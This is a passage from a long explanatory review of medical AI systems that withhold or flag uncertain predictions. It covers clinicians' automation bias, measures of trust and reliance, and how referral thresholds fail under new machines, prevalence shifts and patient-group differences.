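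Bondi and colleagues doubt that their results would hold for other data or for people with more expertise. Two specialists who worked with the Serengeti photographs took the same survey. The notice improved both specialists' accuracy, but otherwise the messages affected them somewhat differently.

### Hiding advice on knee scans

Wang and colleagues (2023), whose work Brown and colleagues build on, estimated how withholding AI advice would affect clinicians diagnosing a torn knee ligament. Forty clinicians each read 200 MRI scans with and without AI, at least two weeks apart. The AI raised their average accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. It corrected a wrong diagnosis in 833 of the 8,000 readings and introduced an error in 132.

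The researchers predicted that the AI's mid-range outputs would mislead clinicians more often than correct them, so they calculated the effect of hiding those outputs. This would have affected only 16 of the 200 scans. Misled readings would have fallen from 132 to 77, corrected readings from 833 to 806, and total errors from 290 to 265.

Nobody read the scans with the AI's output hidden in this way. For the 16 scans, the researchers substituted each clinician's earlier diagnosis without AI, which is the no-system assumption. They also used the same readings to choose which outputs to hide and to estimate the benefit, which tends to overstate it.

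The estimated benefit is small enough for the assumption to matter. Forty clinicians reading 16 scans make 640 diagnoses, and the estimated reduction is 25 errors, or about 4% of diagnoses. If a message that the AI had abstained lowered clinicians' accuracy on these scans by 4 percentage points, the reduction would disappear. In the respiratory experiment, accuracy after the message was 1 point lower than without AI for diagnosis and 7 points lower for treatment. A 1-point drop would leave most of the reduction intact, but a 7-point drop would produce a net increase in errors.

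Withholding advice is meant to keep the AI from misleading clinicians. Asking clinicians would not have revealed this problem, because in interviews after the knee study they denied that the AI had misled them.

### Why clinicians might miss more

Jabbour and colleagues suggest three explanations for the misses, none of which they tested. The simplest is that clinicians read the message as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition. To prevent this, participants had to answer a question about what the message meant before they saw any cases with AI. The correct answer was that the tool might or might not have predicted the condition, and that the clinician should assess it alone. But people can answer correctly and still worry less about a condition when no score appears beside it.

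The diagnoses fit this explanation well. After the message, clinicians diagnosed the condition 7 percentage points less often both in patients who had it and in patients who didn't. This suggests that they had become more reluctant to diagnose it rather than less able to tell the two groups apart. The treatments fit less well, because clinicians treated fewer of the patients with the condition but about as many of those without it.

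The second explanation is availability bias. If a clinician sees scores for pneumonia and heart failure but none for COPD, the first two come to mind more easily and may seem more likely to be the cause. This would also help explain why the photographs gave a different result, since clinicians saw no competing predictions with them. Researchers could test it by withholding one prediction from some clinicians and all three from others.

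The message may also make the case look harder. On a scale from 1 to 4, clinicians rated the difficulty of the affected cases at 1.17 without AI, 1.20 when the AI showed every prediction and 1.27 when it withheld some. Jabbour's team suggest that this may push clinicians from fast, intuitive thinking into slow analysis, and cite research in which clinicians made more diagnostic errors when they thought slowly.

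This explanation seems the weakest. A rise of 0.10 is equivalent to one clinician in ten moving up a single step, and most cases still counted as not at all difficult. Slow thinking also wouldn't obviously cause more misses without more false alarms. Bondi's team started from the same idea, that people infer from the message that a case is hard, but used it to explain why accuracy improved, suggesting that participants may have concentrated more. They did not measure how long people spent on each photograph, so this is also a guess.

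### Wording and training

The experiments used different messages, which makes them harder to compare. Clinicians might read "The model defers to you" as meaning that they are better placed to judge, or that the matter isn't worth the model's attention. The wildlife study used "AI model deferred". In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, an experiment on personal finance, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) used "No advice available", which people could also take for a technical fault. They withheld advice at random, so the message carried no information about the decision itself, although the abstentions changed how readily people accepted advice at other times. PRAIM's software showed nothing, and at first a blank could mean that the examination was either uncertain or highly suspicious.

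None of these studies compared different phrasings of an abstention on the same task. Bondi and colleagues came closest, but they varied whether the notice and the prediction appeared, not how the notice was worded. A clearer message for the respiratory cases might be "No prediction for COPD. This is not evidence for or against it. Please assess it separately." This wording would be accurate only if COPD were as common after an abstention as in other patients. If it isn't, the screen could show how often past patients with the same message had COPD, so that clinicians wouldn't have to guess, but neither version has been tested.

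Another option is to hide all of a patient's predictions whenever one of them is unreliable. This would remove the competing scores, but clinicians would also lose many good predictions. In the respiratory experiment, the 23 patients with poor predictions had 69 predictions in total, of which 41 were good and 28 were bad.

Clinicians could also choose when to see a prediction. Giacchetta and colleagues compared this with a learned rule for when to show it, in two experiments outside medicine. The rule did better than people's own choices in one experiment and about as well in the other. Their analysis suggests that people may follow a prediction more when they ask for it than when it appears automatically. A button that reveals the hidden prediction might therefore bring back some of the automation bias that withholding is meant to prevent.

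Jabbour's team recommend formal training to remind clinicians to consider the conditions on which the AI has abstained. Their experiment included a brief version of this, the compulsory question, but misses still rose. Every clinician in the withholding group had to answer it, so the study can't show whether it helped a little or not at all.

Longer training has had mixed results outside medicine. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021) used examples to teach participants which topics an AI handled well or badly. Afterwards they were better at recognising when to answer on their own, but not when to rely on the AI. They accepted its wrong answers more often than people who had not been taught. The researchers suspect that some participants who already agreed with the AI pressed the button to use its answer because this took less effort than entering the answer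 themselves.

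## Does flagging uncertain cases improve trust or only shift it?

A system that flags its doubtful predictions instead of withholding them can reduce errors only by changing how clinicians treat its advice. Flags would clearly help if they led clinicians to follow right advice more often and wrong advice less often. But clinicians might instead check flagged cases more carefully and unflagged cases less carefully. They would then catch more errors in flagged cases and fewer in unflagged ones, so the total number of errors could rise or fall.

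Some shift of this kind is sensible, because clinicians' time is limited. A doctor who spends 30 seconds on each of 1,000 cases takes as long as one who spends 90 seconds on each of 200 flagged cases and 15 seconds on each of the other 800. If most errors are in the flagged cases, the second doctor may well catch more of them.

### Flags in the 1,000-case example

In the earlier example, a model made 100 errors on 1,000 cases, 60 of them among the 200 cases it was most uncertain about. Suppose it flags those 200 cases instead of referring them, and clinicians review all 1,000. If they would catch half of the errors without flags, but only 20% of the unflagged errors with flags, then whether flagging increases the total depends on how many of the 60 flagged errors they catch.

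| | No flags | Flags, 80% of flagged errors caught | Flags, 65% of flagged errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught among the 60 flagged errors | 30 | 48 | 39 |
| Caught among the 40 unflagged errors | 20 | 8 | 8 |
| Errors that remain | 50 | 44 | 53 |

The two outcomes with flags would look similar to someone who studied only the flagged cases, where clinicians do better than before in both. Flags break even when clinicians catch 70% of the flagged errors. In general, they reduce the number of uncaught errors if

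share of errors flagged × rise in the catch rate for flagged errors > share of errors unflagged × fall in the catch rate for unflagged errors

Here, clinicians catch 30 percentage points fewer of the unflagged errors, which are 40% of the total. To catch more errors overall, they have to raise their catch rate on the flagged 60% by more than 20 points. With a worse uncertainty score, the flagged cases might contain only 40 of the 100 errors. Clinicians would then have to raise their catch rate on those by more than 45 points, from 50% to over 95%.

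Clinicians can also overrule predictions that were right. The model is right about 900 cases, 140 of them flagged. If clinicians wrongly overrule 5% of right predictions without flags, they add 45 errors to the 50 they failed to catch, for a total of 95. With flags, they might overrule only 2.5% of the unflagged right predictions, which adds 19 errors. If they also overrule 10% of the flagged right predictions (14 cases) and catch 80% of the flagged errors, the total falls to 77. But if they overrule 30% of the flagged right predictions (42 cases), the total rises to 105. Clinicians who take a flag to mean "probably wrong" could easily overrule that many, even though 70% of the flagged predictions are right.

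### Measuring trust and reliance

Researchers measure trust, which is an attitude, by asking people how much they believe in a system, and reliance, which is behaviour, by watching whether people follow its advice. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, measured both in 223 dermatologists. Each dermatologist rated 24 pictures of skin lesions on a scale from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), then saw an AI's rating and could change their own. The researchers had made the AI wrong on 5 of the 24 pictures.

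A common measure of reliance is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final rating − first rating) / (AI's rating − first rating)

A dermatologist who starts at 40, sees an AI rating of 80 and moves to 50 has a weight of advice of 0.25. The average in this experiment was only about 0.1. But the weight of advice doesn't depend on whether the advice was right, so it can't measure appropriate reliance. Küper's team therefore used two more measures. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched to the right answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people kept their answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong.

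*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports the same measures for 46 physicians who answered medical questions with a language model.

| | Dermatologists with an image classifier | Physicians with a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Right without AI | 63.9% | 70.8% |
| Right with AI | 64.9% | 82.6% |
| Relative AI reliance | 10.0% | 64.3% |
| Relative self-reliance | 85.6% | 64.6% |

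When the model's answer was wrong and theirs was right, the physicians switched to the model's answer about a third of the time, but their accuracy still rose by 12 points. The dermatologists were much harder to mislead and gained only 1 point. They kept a wrong answer despite correct advice 1,245 times and abandoned a correct answer for wrong advice 82 times. A dermatologist who accepted every AI rating would have rated 79% of the lesions correctly.

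Flags mainly warn people against wrong advice. For these dermatologists, even perfect warnings could have prevented only those 82 errors in 5,352 decisions. They had far more to gain from following right advice, so the absence of a flag might have helped them more than a flag, provided they took the absence as a reason to reconsider their own answer. Their apparent stubbornness is partly due to the scoring, though. Küper's team counted any rating from 41 to 60 as wrong, so a dermatologist who followed the advice by moving from 45 to 58 on a malignant lesion was still marked wrong.

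Dermatologists who trusted the AI more followed right advice more often but resisted wrong advice less often. More experienced dermatologists showed the opposite pattern. Simply raising trust would therefore tend to replace one kind of error with the other. Stated trust also predicted behaviour only weakly. The paper reports that it explained 24% of the variation in relative AI reliance and 21% in relative self-reliance, but the test statistics imply only about 6% and 4%.

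Most research on trust relies on what people say. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies and found that 57 measured trust. Of these, 41 used participants' ratings, 17 observed behaviour, and only 6 compared trust with whether the AI was right. The review warns against treating a rise in reported trust as evidence of appropriate reliance.

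In a small experiment reported in *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed outlines that an AI had drawn on spinal MRI scans, both with and without information about its uncertainty. With that information, their average trust score rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and the average review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. The physicians may have spent less time on areas where the AI was certain and concentrated on the rest, or they may just have checked less. The trust scores and total review times are consistent with either explanation.

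Measuring appropriate reliance requires knowing which advice was right, and the labels used to judge this can be wrong. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) found that people accepted wrong AI advice in 15.6% of trials when judged by the original image labels. Leaving out 23 ambiguous images reduced this to 11.4%, and scoring the other 27 against independent radiologists reduced it to 7.8%. The rate of wrongly rejecting AI advice fell from 19.1% to 11.4%. These differences came from the choice of images and labels, not from any change in behaviour. This dependence on labels is a particular problem for research on flags, because an uncertainty score tends to flag ambiguous images, where the labels are least reliable.

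### Traffic lights on ChatGPT's advice

Physicians do worse when a chatbot gives them bad advice, even after training in AI. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training could consult ChatGPT on six written cases. Those whose version contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower than the others.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested whether coloured signals could reduce this effect in a randomised trial (*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*). Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendation for each. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw a traffic-light signal and a numerical rating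 for each, and a reminder of how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests.

According to the trial's registry entry from Lahore University of Management Sciences, the researchers planned to set the colours using three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1). Each model would rate its confidence in the recommendation. The light would be red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only if all three models gave 100%. A standard safety warning would stay on the screen even when the light was green.

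Reviewers scored each diagnosis and the reasoning behind it without knowing which group the physician was in. Physicians who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on average, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9 points. This is the best evidence that warnings about individual cases can help physicians, but it doesn't establish that the traffic light caused the difference, because the reminder about ChatGPT's accuracy appeared with it and might have made physicians more cautious about every recommendation. A trial with two more groups, one for each cue alone, could separate their effects.

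General caution would look more useful in this trial than in a clinic, because half of the trial's recommendations were wrong. Suppose the signals make physicians overrule wrong advice 20 percentage points more often and right advice 10 points more often, and that physicians who overrule wrong advice reach the right diagnosis. If 50 of 100 recommendations are wrong, the signals prevent 10 errors and cause 5. If only 10 are wrong, they prevent 2 and cause 9.

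Planted errors may also be easier to flag than a model's own. GPT-5.1 generated the advice and was also one of the three judges. A judge that would have made the same mistake is unlikely to detect it, whereas all three may detect an error that a researcher inserted. In real use, more errors would probably get an orange or green light.

Cases where the AI was wrong but showed a green light would most directly test whether physicians had relaxed their checking. The registered plan included comparing the effect across signal colours, but the published abstract gives only the overall difference. That difference could come from large gains on red cases and losses on green ones, or from gains on both.

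### Random confidence scores

Another experiment tested how physicians respond to an AI's stated confidence. American researchers gave 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. The advice was right for six X-rays and wrong for two. The researchers gave each piece of advice a random confidence figure between 65% and 94%, so advice at 90% was no more likely to be right than advice at 70%.

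There was no evidence that the confidence figure affected how useful physicians found the advice or how confident they were in their own diagnosis. This doesn't show that they would ignore a real flag, because the figures were random and ignoring them was the right response, although the physicians had no way of knowing they were random. The figures also never fell below 65%, and there was no comparison group without them.

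The AI's stated confidence did have some effect on diagnoses. The AI explained its advice either by drawing a box around the suspicious area or by showing a typical example of the disease. When the advice was right, 93% of diagnoses were correct overall with boxes, compared with 85% with examples. Boxes had this advantage for non-radiologists only when the stated confidence was high, and for radiologists only when it was low. The researchers suggest that non-radiologists found confident advice with a box especially persuasive, while radiologists were especially sceptical of unconfident advice without one.

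Physicians did not rate either type of explanation as significantly more useful than the other, although one led to noticeably better diagnoses. Asking them which they preferred would not have revealed this difference. The boxes also made physicians agree with the AI more quickly, whether it was right or wrong. When the AI's advice was wrong, only about a quarter of diagnoses were correct with either type of explanation.

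The dermatologists in Küper's experiment also saw random confidence ratings, which the computer placed at random between 15 and 25 points from one end of the scale. Researchers can use random ratings to test whether a number sways people, but to test whether flags make reliance more appropriate, they need flags that actually mark the less reliable advice.

### Asking physicians to judge the advice

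A system could ask physicians to consider whether the AI is right in every case, instead of flagging some cases. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, tested this with 20 physicians in Japan. Each read 20 medical histories, with a list of ten possible diagnoses from an AI that many Japanese clinics use, and had three minutes per case to name up to three diagnoses. The list contained the right diagnosis in half of the cases. Ten of the physicians also had to say whether they thought the right diagnosis was on the list.

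Physicians who had to answer the question diagnosed 41.5% of the cases correctly, compared with 46% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With ten people in each group, the study could have detected only a large effect.

The answers suggest why the question was of little use:

| | List contained the diagnosis | List did not contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician thought it did | 87 | 64 |
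| Physician thought it did not | 13 | 36 |

The physicians accepted three quarters of all the lists and recognised only 36 of the 100 that were wrong. They had some ability to tell good lists from bad ones, as they were somewhat more likely to accept the good ones. But a prompt to think about the AI's reliability gives physicians no new information about it, whereas a good flag does. The physicians who answered the question also tended to overestimate the AI's accuracy, which was 50%. Their typical estimate was 72.5%, compared with 45% in the other group, although chance could explain the gap between the groups.

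Sakamoto and colleagues found that when physicians correctly judged whether the AI's list included the right diagnosis, they diagnosed the patient correctly 54.5% of the time, compared with 20.8% when they misjudged the list. The link remained after they adjusted for how common and how typical each disease was. Knowing the diagnosis probably explains why physicians got both right, since a physician who recognises the disease can easily see whether it is on the list. The finding therefore doesn't show that better judgement of the AI would improve diagnosis.

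### Can people learn what a flag means?

Two experiments outside medicine tested how people adjust to an AI over repeated decisions. In the first, reported in Li and Steyvers's *Learning to Trust* (2026), people learned to correct for misleading confidence scores in less than ten minutes. In each of 50 rounds, 200 online participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots. An AI then said which colour was more common and how confident it was, and participants judged whether it was right. After each round, they learned whether they had judged correctly. There were equal numbers of each colour, so participants could do well only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy.

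| The AI's confidence | Correct judgements, first 10 rounds | Correct judgements, last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Well centred | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (more confident when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

When the AI's confidence was too high, participants at first accepted 62% of its wrong answers, but by the end only 19%. They also accepted more of its right answers. A designer would want both changes from flags. Reversed confidence scores were much harder to learn. In that group, 44% of participants were still right in at most 60% of the last 20 rounds, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

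Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple model. If the AI reports confidence c, the participant believes it is right with probability v, where

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is the participant's baseline trust and w is their sensitivity to the AI's confidence. Changing b raises or lowers trust in every answer. Raising w makes participants trust confident answers more and doubtful ones less. After each round, both values change in proportion to how wrong the participant's expectation was.

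Participants started with b at about 0.6, meaning they believed that an AI reporting 50% confidence was right about 65% of the time. With the overconfident AI, b fell to −1.9, which lowered that figure to about 13%, while w rose from about 0.6 to nearly 3. Participants therefore trusted the AI's uncertain answers much less but still trusted its very confident ones.

Clinicians would learn much more slowly than participants in the dot task, who saw about 25 errors in 50 rounds because the AI was wrong half the time. A clinician whose system is wrong in 10% of cases would need about 250 cases to see as many, and would have to find out the true diagnosis each time, which can take years in breast screening. The experiment's confidence scores were also far more informative than most medical ones, since a person who used them perfectly could have judged 97% of the answers correctly. Participants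 had no evidence of their own, whereas a clinician has to weigh the AI's confidence against what they can see.

Without feedback, people may treat a confidence score as a rough cue rather than a probability. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), an experiment on how people check language models' answers, found that participants often used the model's uncertainty this way. Some complained that they could not tell where the figures came from, and others noticed that the model's certainty did not always match the quality of its answers. Many checked the answers even when the screen showed no uncertainty, because they already knew that AI makes mistakes.

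The second experiment, a personal finance study by Wolczynski and colleagues, gave people no feedback, which is closer to a clinician's situation. Each of the 455 participants made eight decisions. One group got AI advice every time, and the other got none on two of the middle four decisions. The researchers measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation in the last two decisions, when both groups got advice.

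| | Advice every time | Advice sometimes withheld |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated themselves as experts | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The self-rated experts (the top 30% by self-assessment) accepted more of the later advice if the AI had sometimes abstained. Everyone else accepted less, but this fall was not statistically significant in the main model. The two groups' responses did differ significantly. Actual skill did not explain this difference, since accuracy before seeing any advice did not change the effect of abstention.

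Abstention seems to have kept the experts from becoming less receptive to the AI's advice. Among those whose own first answer was wrong, acceptance fell from 57% to 41% over the session when the AI always gave advice. When it sometimes abstained, acceptance was 61% before the first abstention and 67% afterwards. The experts who had seen abstentions also found the task less mentally tiring. Wolczynski's team think this lower fatigue is why they remained receptive, but estimate that it accounts for only about 2 percentage points of the increase in acceptance.

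This result shows that what a system does on some decisions can change how people treat its advice on others. The experts' stated confidence in the AI's recommendations did not rise measurably, so a questionnaire about trust might have missed the change. Because the advice was always right, the experiment can't show whether the experts had become better at recognising good advice or would also have accepted bad advice more readily. If clinicians reacted in the same way to a system that flags its doubts, they would follow more of its unflagged advice, including the errors.

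### Do clinicians check unflagged cases less?

None of these clinical experiments measured whether flags make clinicians miss more errors in unflagged cases. The closest is the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues. Clinicians in that experiment did about equally well on the visible predictions whether or not the system withheld others, but nearly all the visible predictions were right.

The evidence from real care concerns "normal" tags, which mark cases where clinicians can relax, rather than flags for cases that need more care. In the German screening study by Eisemann and colleagues, radiologists read the tagged mammograms faster and found fewer cancers among them than the control group's rate would predict. Less careful reading because of the tags could explain both results, but both have other possible explanations.

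Interviews from Singapore suggest that such tags reassure doctors too. Kuang, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage Program*, spoke to 20 doctors at a clinic where software sorted chest X-rays into normal and abnormal. Doctors could act on a "normal" result at once, and a radiologist checked the X-ray by the next day. Many valued this because they could send patients home sooner. One said the software's high sensitivity gave her "mental reassurance that it's most likely to be normal".

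The doctors were more cautious about "abnormal" results than "normal" ones. The clinic had set the software to miss as little as possible, so it raised many false alarms, and some doctors preferred to wait for the radiologist. But the "normal" results were not especially safe to act on alone, since about 9% of the X-rays that the software classed as normal in the clinic's earlier validation were abnormal. Kuang and colleagues interviewed doctors about their habits but did not measure how carefully the doctors looked at each X-ray.

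A trial could measure this by giving the same cases to clinicians with and without flags. The trial would have to use flags from a real uncertainty score and the model's own errors, so that some errors would go unflagged, as they do in practice. In the 1,000-case example, 1 in 20 unflagged predictions is wrong. If each group had 50 clinicians and each clinician judged 20 unflagged cases, a group would face about 50 unflagged errors. That should be enough to detect a fall from 50% to 20% in the share of these errors that clinicians catch. Detecting a fall from 50% to 40% would take nearly 400 unflagged errors in each group.

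## How does a threshold fail after deployment, and how can that be caught?

Developers usually set a referral threshold before a system is deployed, using past cases from particular machines and patients. When the machines or patients change, a system with the same threshold can refer far too many cases or too few. Clinicians notice excess referrals within days, but too few referrals can look like a lighter workload, and the resulting errors may stay hidden for years.

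### New machines and new hospitals

Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran one commercial AI on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme that used three models of X-ray machine. They simulated an AI that decides alone and flags every examination scoring at least 23 out of 100.

| Machine | Median score, all women | Median score, cancers found at screening | Flagged | Sensitivity |
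|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 10 | 75 | 23.5% | 90.5% |
| GE | 8 | 74 | 22.7% | 90.5% |
| Philips | 3 | 28 | 5.0% | 65.7% |

The Philips machine took a quarter of the mammograms but accounted for 12 of the 16 screening-detected cancers that the AI failed to flag. An executive at the AI's developer told the researchers that the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, so the Philips images may have differed from those the AI was trained on. A low score is read as a confident "normal", so a system that automatically clears low-scoring examinations could have cleared some of these women without a radiologist seeing their images.

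Using a separate threshold for each machine helped only partly. A threshold of 16 for the Philips machine raised its sensitivity to 77.1%, but 8 of 35 cancers were still not flagged. Blum and colleagues chose and tested these thresholds on the same women, so the results would probably be somewhat worse in other women. The researchers suggest that some programmes may have to stop using AI on certain machines.

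A software update on the X-ray machine can make a threshold fail. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* tested a different AI on 55,916 examinations from a Scottish programme. At the vendor's original threshold, the AI would have recalled 47.7% of the women, whereas the programme had recalled 5.0%. The vendor then set a local threshold, which lowered the monthly recall rate to 8–13%. After the machines' software was upgraded, the rate rose to 24–39%, although nobody had changed the AI. The first human reader's recall rate and accuracy barely changed. With separate thresholds for the old and new software, the AI would have recalled 13.0% of women and found 91.4% of the cancers that screening had detected.

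The thyroid ultrasound system built by Sadib and colleagues referred 31% of images from the dataset the team had developed it on, but 84% when they applied it unchanged to images from another source. Its ability to rank cancers above harmless nodules also fell, from 0.94 to 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Referring most of the images was safer than confidently clearing them, but it would have saved radiologists little work.

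### A change in prevalence

A score can also change its meaning when the images look the same as before. A predicted probability combines the evidence in the image with how common the disease was in the training data. If the disease is more or less common in a new clinic, but sick and healthy patients otherwise look the same, the corrected probability follows from

new odds = old odds × (odds of disease in the new clinic / odds of disease in the old one)

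Suppose developers calibrate a system for screening, where 0.6% of women have cancer, and let it clear anyone with a probability of cancer below 1%. A hospital then uses it in a clinic for women with symptoms, where 6% have cancer. There, a woman with a score of 1% has a nearly 10% probability of cancer. With the costs used earlier for Chow's rule, clearing her has an expected cost of 9.7, compared with 1 for referring her, but the system would still clear anyone who scored just below 1%.

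Moving a system to a clinic with less disease has the opposite effect, and healthy patients fill the referral queue. The formula is only approximate in practice, because patients with symptoms often have larger, more obvious tumours than those found by screening.

Sadib's team calculated how often their system's suggestions would be right at different prevalences, assuming that it handled malignant and benign nodules as before. If 5% of nodules were malignant, about 1 in 2,000 of its suggestions against a biopsy would be wrong, compared with about 1 in 48 if 70% were malignant. Over the same range, the share of its biopsy recommendations that were right would rise from 29% to 95%.

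Conformal guarantees can fail under the same change. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) showed this by resampling a set of tissue images to change how common each class was. The guarantee held on the original mix but failed on the new one. The paper's remedy is to recalibrate on a new set of labelled cases.

### Poor images in Thailand

Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy referred many patients because their eye photographs were of poor quality. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand. The nurses had previously sent photographs to a specialist and waited up to 10 weeks for an answer, which the AI could in principle give in under 10 minutes.

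The developers of Google's medical AI had set it to reject images below a quality threshold to protect accuracy. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* reports that nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people without a car or paid leave. Nurses were frustrated when they could see no disease in a rejected image, and some spent time trying to retake or edit it.

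These referrals could overwhelm the specialists. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, and it aimed to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year. If the system rejected a fifth of those screened, each specialist would get 2,700 extra referrals a year.

Better lighting might have prevented many of the rejections, so the uncertainty came more from the clinic than from the patients' eyes. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* puts the share of images rejected in Thailand at 8% to 39%, a range that also suggests local conditions mattered a great deal. A test on good photographs would have missed the problem. Google's team considered training nurses to use their judgement in borderline cases and adjusting the model to handle imperfect images.

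### Good averages and missed conditions

A threshold can also be unsafe from the first day even if the usual measures look good. In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner tested models that predict which of 25 conditions an intensive care patient has. Their main model, which combined patients' records with chest X-rays, had an average calibration error of 2 percentage points overall, but 49 points among patients who had the condition in question.

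The model also did worse when it could abstain. Its score for ranking sick patients above healthy ones was 0.74 on all cases, but averaged 0.71 across referral rates. Some of the drop came from very high referral rates, where few sick patients remained. The score improved with referral for some conditions but stayed near chance for others.

This can happen with a rare condition. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have it. The model gives 150 patients a probability of 33%, and 50 of them are sick. It gives the other 850 a probability of 6%, and 50 of them are sick too. With a cut-off of 50%, it classifies everyone as healthy and is wrong about 10%. If it refers the 150 uncertain patients, its error rate on the rest falls to 6%. But the referred patients were the ones with the higher predicted risk, and the model misses all 50 sick patients among those it keeps. Because it gives all 850 the same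 probability, its ranking score falls from 0.69 to 0.5, which is no better than chance.

Referral still helps somewhat here, because clinicians see half of the sick patients. But a hospital could mistake the lower error rate for evidence that the retained patients are safe.

Lechuga López and colleagues attribute this to poor calibration on the rarer outcome, and conditions with a larger calibration error among sick patients did tend to have worse selective prediction. But the model in the example is perfectly calibrated overall, and its calibration error among sick patients would still be about 80 points, because it gives them a high probability of being healthy when all of them are sick. The 49 points may therefore partly reflect how rare the conditions were and how hard they were to detect.

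If so, better calibration alone won't solve the problem. Temperature scaling left the average ranking score under referral unchanged. Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised the score from 0.71 to 0.76, even though overall calibration error more than doubled. However, the gains varied between conditions and were rarely statistically significant. The study used past data from a single intensive care benchmark, so other hospitals may see a different pattern. A hospital can check for the problem by counting the misses for each condition among retained cases.

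### Gaps between groups of patients

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* that referral can widen differences in accuracy between groups. One of their five tests used chest X-rays of patients with pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then does badly on patients with fluid but no tube, who are the most likely to be undiagnosed.

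To explain the widening gap, Jones and colleagues gave each prediction a "margin", which is the model's confidence, counted as positive if the prediction is right and negative if it is wrong. Referral removes the cases with margins close to zero. The remaining cases are mostly confident right answers if most of a group's margins are positive, and mostly confident errors if most are negative. In the table, the same threshold applies to three invented groups, whose margins are assumed to follow bell curves with the same spread.

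| Accuracy on all cases | Share retained | Accuracy on retained cases |
|---|---|---|
| 84% | 52% | 96% |
| 60% | 33% | 68% |
| 40% | 33% | 32% |

The middle group gains from referral, but less than the first group does, and the third group loses.

The results on real data were similar. In a language task, referring half of all cases raised accuracy from 77% to 95% in the second-worst group and from 65% to 75% in the worst. In a test on photographs of faces, accuracy in the worst group fell as the model referred more cases. On the chest X-rays, it sometimes rose and sometimes fell. When the researchers trained models to be about equally accurate in every group, referral improved accuracy in all of them, but this training method requires knowing each patient's group.

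These accuracies cover only retained cases. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes that uncertainty tends to be concentrated in under-represented groups, so a system will often refer more of their cases. Patients in these groups then get more attention from clinicians, which could narrow the gap in team error between groups if the clinicians diagnose these cases accurately. These patients may also wait longer or travel further, as the patients in Thailand did.

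Some group differences come from the threshold itself. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models at two hospitals with data on race. Within each hospital, no model ranked X-rays significantly better for one racial group than another. But at a shared threshold, false alarm rates differed significantly between racial groups in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The median differences were 12 and 6 false alarms per 100 healthy X-rays. Groups with the fewest false alarms also tended to have the most misses.

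This pattern arises when one group's scores are higher overall, whether or not its members are sick. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining each group's threshold before retraining a model, although they did not test any correction. Changing the threshold wouldn't help patients with fluid but no chest tube, because the model has learned to detect the wrong feature.

### A lopsided queue

Referral also changes the mix of cases that clinicians see. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, tested three referral methods on chest X-rays, using a training set in which about 3% of patients had a collapsed lung. When the methods referred about 10% of all cases, they referred 38% to 48% of those with a collapsed lung. The researchers wanted to know how this skewed mix affects the clinicians who read the X-rays.

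In one study, 226 members of the public sorted 150 pictures of galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth". Participants saw either an even mix or one in which 90% of the pictures belonged to one class. Average accuracy was 75% with the even mix and about 65% with the uneven ones. People did worse on a class when it was common. They recognised 72% of smooth galaxies when these made up half the pictures, but only 62% when they made up 90%.

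This is the reverse of the usual finding in visual search, where people miss whatever is rare. Pesenti and colleagues think participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row. In an exploratory analysis, people in the lopsided groups who switched answers after a long run were more likely to be wrong.

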